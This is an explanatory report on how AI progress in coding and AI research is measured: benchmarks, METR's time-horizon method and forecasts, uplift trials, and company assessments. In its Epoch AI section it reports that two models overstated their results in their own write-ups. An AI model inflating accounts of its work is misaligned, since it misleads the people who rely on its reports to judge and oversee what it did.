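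In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault matters for test-time compute because, without a reliable test, a model has to choose among its own attempts, and extra attempts help much less if it chooses badly.

Between the two rounds, the best average score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, but OpenAI's newer model did no better than its older one. A handful of tasks can't show how fast models are improving, and changes in the tasks or the grading could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that part of its work.

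SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, also found that a model can score high overall and still be weak at programming. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering.

AI has also improved quickly from a low level on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients would pay for, from architecture and animation to web apps, and only a small part of it is programming. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better software around the models contributed to that rise.

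Experts are therefore accepting more AI work than before, but test scores have also risen, so this doesn't show that the gap between test results and expert judgments is closing. Measuring that gap in current models would require repeating METR's maintainer study with them.

### Implementing an idea and inventing one

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

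Two newer models already had information about the human method, so their task was mostly to reproduce it. They did better but still did not fully succeed.

The comparison is harsh on the AI because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and many other people may have spent months on ideas that didn't. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short of the published method. The comparison also uses only one method, which is a small sample.

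But a study that used different problems came to a similar conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both.

This weakness counts much more against the forecast milestone of a superhuman AI researcher than against that of a superhuman coder, because the coder doesn't have to choose the experiments. The coder would still need to notice when a setting had ruined an experiment.

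### Why these benchmarks can't show superhuman skill

A chess engine can show that it is better than the champion by winning. On SWE-bench, no model can outscore humans, because the human fix for each bug passes the tests by definition, which makes the human score 100%. A model that also scored 100% would have matched various programmers on individual bugs, but the score would not measure how it compares with the best of them.

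A person working under the model's conditions also wouldn't score 100%. The original programmers often knew the project well, could ask colleagues and had as long as they needed. A strong engineer who had never seen the code might solve 60% of the tasks, or 95%, given an afternoon for each. Without that figure, a model's 80% could be far below human level or well above it. Faulty tests make high scores even harder to interpret. If the tests reject valid fixes for 5% of the tasks, a flawless engineer scores 95%, and a model that scores 98% has probably seen some of the answers.

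An index that combines many benchmarks has the same limitation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 167 for software engineering and GPT-6 Astra a score of 164. These scores rank the two models but don't compare either with a human engineer.

Expert review avoids some of these problems, but it is also limited in what it can show about superhuman ability. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so an AI with the same acceptance rate would match the programmers who wrote them, even though the maintainers would send back almost a third of its work. A higher rate would suggest that it was better than those programmers at small fixes. An agent that won every comparison on the Remote Labor Index would have beaten only the one professional hired for each project, who may not be among the best in the field.

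A fair test would give leading engineers and an AI the same unseen projects, the same amount of time and the same chance to answer reviewers' comments. Maintainers would choose between the patches without knowing who wrote them. RE-Bench comes closer to this than SWE-bench because an AI can outscore the benchmark's human experts, but its automatic scoring can't measure whether anyone would want to maintain the code.

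## Measuring the length of task that AI can finish

METR, the group that ran the maintainer studies, also measures the length of task an AI can finish, because a benchmark score of 80% doesn't show how large a job an AI can handle. METR counts length as the time a skilled person would need. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure the AI's own working time, which may be ten minutes or a whole day.

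METR's time-horizon chart has become very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The 66 shortest, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The others take from about a minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

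People with relevant expertise first attempted the tasks, over 800 times in all, and METR used the average time of the successful attempts as a task's length. Each AI then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success p at each task length:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

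Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 0.5. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and b that make the AI's actual successes and failures most likely.

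Suppose an imaginary AI makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Human time | Successes in 100 attempts | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 65 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 35 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 10 | 11% |

The best fit has h at two hours and b at 0.71. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.71 gives 1.95, so the 80% horizon is two hours halved 1.95 times, or about 31 minutes. The same calculation gives about 80 seconds for a 99% chance, though that is far outside the range of the data.

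Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If an AI failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The wider gap suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. Models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

The people also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. They were skilled professionals but not the best in the world, and METR used them to measure the tasks rather than to set a score to beat. An AI with a long time horizon is therefore not necessarily superhuman. It could finish half of all month-long projects and still be worse at them than a top engineer.

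### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Later measurements rose faster:

| Reported | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
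| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the GPT-5 figure and also lists GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with one of the method's authors, and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR changed its tasks twice during this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

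The first change came in January 2026, when METR added more long tasks to the suite. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, so they could not separate models that succeeded at nearly all of them. The revised suite left the estimated doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged, at about 196 days, but lowered the estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025.

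METR made its second change in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

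The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings in the 20 months between the two reports, or one every four months, which roughly agrees with METR's estimate. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, as in the original paper, the best horizon in November would have been about six hours.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the magazine he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that understanding them would take much more work.

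Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score. But the 27-hour figure applies to tasks where someone has already decided what counts as success, so it leaves out designing useful tests, which is a large part of AI research.

### Extrapolating the trend

The time until AI reaches a given horizon is

doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours, which is 6.2 doublings. The table shows how much the answer depends on the doubling time and the success rate. The last row assumes the 80% horizon is now a fifth of 27 hours.

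| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours), 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work-year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Work-year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |

Counting from November 2026, AI would finish tasks that take a person a work-year, with 50% success, in September 2028 at the faster pace and in June 2030 at the slower pace of doubling every seven months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the same kind of calculation and expected AI to reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. The November figures give earlier dates for a work-month, about August 2027 at the faster pace and mid-2028 at the slower one.

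The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, as in faster-than-exponential forecasts such as AI 2027, AI would reach work-year tasks in about 17 months, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time. If each takes 10% longer, it would take about 29 months. Results from one or two new models would not be enough to tell these paths apart reliably.

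The trend could slow down or speed up. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured came as developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, partly by shifting computing power from other kinds of training, which can't continue indefinitely. On the other hand, a person who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one, so the later doublings may require less new skill than the early ones. AI tools may also speed up the research that produces the next models.

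METR could hardly use its method to check the forecast directly, because it would have to pay for 100 years of skilled work to time two people on each of 50 year-long tasks.

### Objections to the measurements

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require little knowledge of a larger project. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working and whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau.

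So messiness seems to shorten horizons without slowing their growth, at least in the range METR tested. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out slower progress on the full range of work needed to automate a software engineer's job, and the poor results on judgment tasks in November are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

METR's testers know the field but not the particular project. An employee knows where the relevant code is, which bugs have occurred before, and whether the company would prefer a quick repair or a thorough one. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to work through issues from METR's own internal software.

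A job that takes a maintainer one hour could therefore count as a task of 5 to 18 hours. This difference matters if an AI is to replace experienced staff. METR replies that when it used the contractors' times, its horizons matched the AI's performance on these issues. The measure is then consistent, but it compares AI with a capable newcomer.

Cotra, who works at METR, warned in March that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR had often guessed how long the long ones take humans. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its revised suite had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

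Cotra's forecast shows that a single measurement can be misleading. In January she guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November, METR's best figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

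METR added the harder tasks in November to help with this problem, because it can't locate the 50% point unless a model fails some tasks and completes others.

**Uncertain human times.** METR's original analysis treated the time humans need for each task as exactly known, although some times were based on very few attempts and others were guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were off by as much as people usually differ from each other, every horizon could move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

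METR averaged the times of only the successful human attempts, which left out people who worked for hours and gave up, so the recorded times probably understate how hard the tasks were. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all horizons equally doesn't change how fast they grow. Even if the horizons were off by a factor of 2.3, the projected date when AI can finish a work-year task would shift by only about four months at the November pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who work faster. That bias might matter more, because it would make the recorded times for those tasks too short, and AI horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

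The usual chart gives every doubling of task length the same height, but each doubling is not necessarily an equal gain in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. Without equal steps, a claim that AI is "improving exponentially" depends partly on the choice of scale.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He let the data determine the shape of the curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

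This is a reason not to fit one straight trend through all the years since 2019, because models could cross the flat stretch quickly without improving much. It does not explain the fast growth since then, because the best models were already past 30 minutes in March 2025. Between there and 27 hours, each doubling in length brought a real increase in difficulty, at least as far as Fithian's data reach.

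Even if doublings of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, the horizon still has a practical meaning, because it describes which tasks an AI can do now. The extrapolation is more open to this objection, because it assumes that the next six doublings will be about as hard as the last five, and there are very few tasks of those lengths to check this against.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

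AI companies can also see how agents do on work that their own staff give them. In November 2026 OpenAI published its second report on this subject, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

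Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but had not significantly sped up the whole process.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when he used benchmark estimates for the same models that the companies had studied.

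Naam calculated the figure of 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index; METR did not measure it. METR's best result in November was 27 hours, but at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, it is about 5.4 hours, 27 times OpenAI's internal figure and 36 times Google's. These ratios are close to the ones Naam got for matching models, so the very large ratios are probably wrong. A gap of around thirtyfold still remains at 80% success.

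The gap is smaller at 50% success. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of a little under three hours at most. Fitting a curve through that result and Naam's 12-minute figure gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours.

Part of the difference between the two gaps could come from tasks that nobody could do. METR made sure that a person had completed every task at least once, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work. Naam discusses this objection, and its effect can be large. Suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. The imaginary AI from earlier, with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes, must then succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon falls to 8 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 85 minutes.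 An 80% horizon from real work may therefore partly reflect how often people assign impossible tasks.

The human times differ too. METR timed people who were new to the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's first report, from September, sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. If that person is one of OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code, the ratio from METR's internal issues may apply, where newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. A two-hour horizon would then be 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes 27. Familiarity with the code could therefore account for the gap, but METR found the ratio on only a small set of issues, so this is not established.

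Other differences make OpenAI's internal results look better than they would under METR's conditions. An AI classifier judged whether each of OpenAI's tasks had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers choose what to delegate, and may keep tasks they expect agents to fail. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person stepped in at least once, whereas METR's test gives the AI no human help. Udinmwen describes November's 46% as work that agents finished on their own, which would be a stricter standard than September's.

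The two measures are therefore too different to show that METR's chart is wrong. But Naam is right about the chart's practical meaning. A manager who reads that AI has a 27-hour horizon should not expect it to finish work that would take an experienced employee 27 hours. In its September report, OpenAI announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction. That is compatible with a short internal horizon, because an agent can complete some long tasks while failing at many shorter ones.

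Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts than his claim about the gap. If internal horizons are 13 times shorter than benchmark horizons but also double every 3.6 months, they will reach any given length only about 13 months later. But he also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continued, the gap would keep widening. Four months is a short period, though, and the work was changing. OpenAI had reported in September that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improved. When tasks get harder, success rates can rise slowly even if the agents are improving quickly. To tell slower improvement from harder tasks, OpenAI would have to run its newer agents on the tasks that researchers delegated in June.

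## Trials and workplace data on programmers who use AI

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still help a person finish it sooner. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work. An uplift of 1x means no effect, and 2x means the work takes half the time. Estimates for programmers and AI researchers range from slightly below 1x to about 12x, partly because they come from different years and partly because they measure different things.

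### Randomised trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign who uses AI. Early trials tested tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three such trials, run by companies on a total of 4,867 developers. Developers with access to the tool completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%). Less experienced developers gained more.

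METR's trial of February to June 2025 had the opposite result. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up.

The tools of early 2025 are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

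| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI had no effect. METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

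A few missing tasks can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 with AI, an uplift of 2.9x. If the developer submits only the eight small ones, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.05x. The real bias was probably much smaller, since METR believes only a minority of tasks and developers were missing.

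METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some participants worked on another task while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If someone spends an hour on two tasks at once and records an hour for each, AI looks half as useful as it was.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

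### A company that ordered a doubling

Company records include everyone, so they avoid the problem of relying on volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured as merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

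The company approached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 25, AI's estimated effect would be a factor of 1.5/1.25, or 1.2.

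By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The method doesn't count gains that reached every developer in the same month, such as those from automated code review. He and his colleagues therefore estimate AI's total effect as a range, from about 1.5 times if AI caused none of the rise that all developers shared to 2.09 times if it caused all of it.

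Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose whether and how much to use AI. The quarter who used it most roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have raised output, but developers who were already productive may also have used AI more. Under two stricter methods, the average gain from adoption was only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

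Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers, and the company was close to an ideal case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. By April 2026 it was spending $856 per developer each month on its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request.

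AI helped mostly with newer code. In repositories created since 2022, output rose 44% when developers adopted AI, but in older ones the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, which used mature projects. The second trial doesn't support that explanation. Its new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including newer ones, yet they gained less than the returning developers. That gap could be due to chance.

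The extra code had to go through review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it coped by automating much of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

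The share of changes that the company later reversed did not increase, so code quality did not suddenly collapse. That figure wouldn't reflect slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

### From code written to software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through later stages of getting code to users. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. The table combines figures from the paper with others from the same study that MIT Sloan and Quartz (2026) reported. A commit is a saved change to a project's code, and a release is a version published for users.

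| Measure | Increase with interactive agents | Increase with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | – |
| Commits | 140% | 180% |
| Projects | – | 50% |
| Releases | 20% | 30% |

The gains shrink at each step. The researchers also checked four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Releases are an imperfect measure, because some contain more improvements than others. Some of the extra code may have made releases better rather than more frequent, though there is no sign of this in app use so far.

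Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, helps explain the pattern. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on meetings, reviews and deciding what to build. If AI made coding ten times faster, the same work would take 22 hours, an uplift of 1.82x. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 20 hours, so the uplift can't exceed 2x unless AI speeds up that work too. With coding taking no time and the other work halved, the uplift would be 4x.

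A low uplift doesn't prove that AI is bad at coding, because even a superhuman programmer that worked instantly would only double this engineer's output. Fast, cheap help of ordinary quality can save a lot of time, so a high uplift doesn't prove that AI is superhuman either.

Amdahl's law assumes that every product needs the same mix of coding and other work. Economists describe how far the mix can change with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the proportions are fixed and higher if more of one input can make up for less of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low. If the two start with equal weight and human effort stays the same, multiplying AI effort by x multiplies output by

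(½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

With x at 2.8, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and the elasticity comes from the same data as the release figures, so the close match with the observed 30% does not independently confirm the result.

The bottleneck can also move. The company in He and colleagues' study would have run short of reviewers if it had not handed much of the reviewing to AI. Demirer and colleagues' data come from a period when most organisations still worked in their old ways, and the gap between code and releases may narrow as those ways change.

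### What Anthropic's staff report

AI companies use stronger models than the public has, and they have good reason to reorganise their work around them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked its staff how much AI helps them. Heavy users gave a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to one of the company's model reports, which wunan quoted in a forum comment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that by November 2026 staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models.

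In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR criticised the survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the survey was little evidence for that.

Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.5, which gives a rough idea of how far off such answers could be. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much, a reported 2x would be about 1.4x, and 12x would be about 8x. There is no reason to expect the error to stay constant, but it would have to be far larger than in the trial to account for all of the 12x figure.

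The company was more cautious in its official statements than its staff were. In April 2026 it said that its AI progress overall had accelerated by well short of a doubling. In its public risk report that August, it wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under 2 and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

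### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated the uplift this implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic model with an elasticity of 1, the uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

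This is more than Amdahl's law allows for a job that is half coding. But if the mix of work had stayed the same, contributors could not have merged eight times as much useful code, because the other half of the job would have limited them to at most twice as much. Either they changed the mix, for example by running many quick experiments instead of thinking carefully about one, or much of the new code has little value.

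Kwa found that the uplift depends surprisingly little on the elasticity. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, an eightfold rise in code means coding must have become extremely fast, which frees time for everything else. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding would be about 23 times faster and the uplift would still be about 2.7x. At the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, coding would have to be about 270 times faster and researchers would spend under 2% of their time on it, which is hard to believe. The two elasticities describe different things, so they needn't agree, but one would also expect this conflict if many of the new lines were padding.

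Kwa takes that possibility seriously. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the middle estimate of 1.83 applies to Anthropic, its real increase is 4.4 times and the uplift falls to 2.1x. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagrees with Kwa's conclusion, thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the remaining code might be nearly worthless. That would make the real increase about 2.7 times and the uplift about 1.6x.

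Kwa replies that Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. His central estimate is 2.5x. His reply addresses wordiness better than it addresses worthless code, because people write more code of marginal value when writing it takes almost no effort. Anthropic could narrow the range by having AI strip the unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing what is left.

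### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about an AI company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people, and examined internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

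The public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

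METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80% figure are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers.

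Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. In its favour, METR took no payment, disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also admitted that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future. The result went against some expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The assessment led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner.

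The assessment covers only one company. A month earlier, Google's safety report had reported no significant speedup of its research as a whole. The assessment also measures people and AI working together. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. An Automated Coder has to replace human programmers, and a company can double its pace long before it can do without them.

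### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling speed

A company's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and finds better methods. Researchers contribute mainly to the methods, and they need computing power for experiments to find better ones. If every researcher worked twice as fast, progress would therefore speed up by much less than a factor of two.

Cotra works in the other direction, calculating how much faster methods must improve for total progress to double. If better methods and more training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast as they did. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

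In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of improvement in methods is proportional to the square root of researchers' speed. With the same experiment compute, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple that pace. If they worked only twice as fast, methods would improve 1.41 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 1.21 times as fast.

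Cotra estimates an uplift of 4x to 9x, allowing for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's part in it. She then raises this to perhaps 10x, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. A 10x uplift means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

Her result is close to the 12x that staff report, but it depends heavily on METR's uncertain figures. The next table applies her method to the range METR found, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that methods supplied half of the earlier progress. The table leaves out her adjustment for discoveries getting harder.

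| Measured pace of progress | Pace due to AI | Pace of better methods | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.16x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.64x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 2.44x | 6.0x |
| 2.9x | 2.52x | 4.04x | 16x |

With all developers included, METR's figure is 1.4, which gives an uplift close to Kwa's estimate from July. METR's main figure, 1.9, requires an uplift more than twice as large. Kwa's estimate and the larger uplift could both be right, since Kwa counted only help with coding and the models improved between July and October. But the public evidence fits an uplift of 3x about as well as one of 10x.

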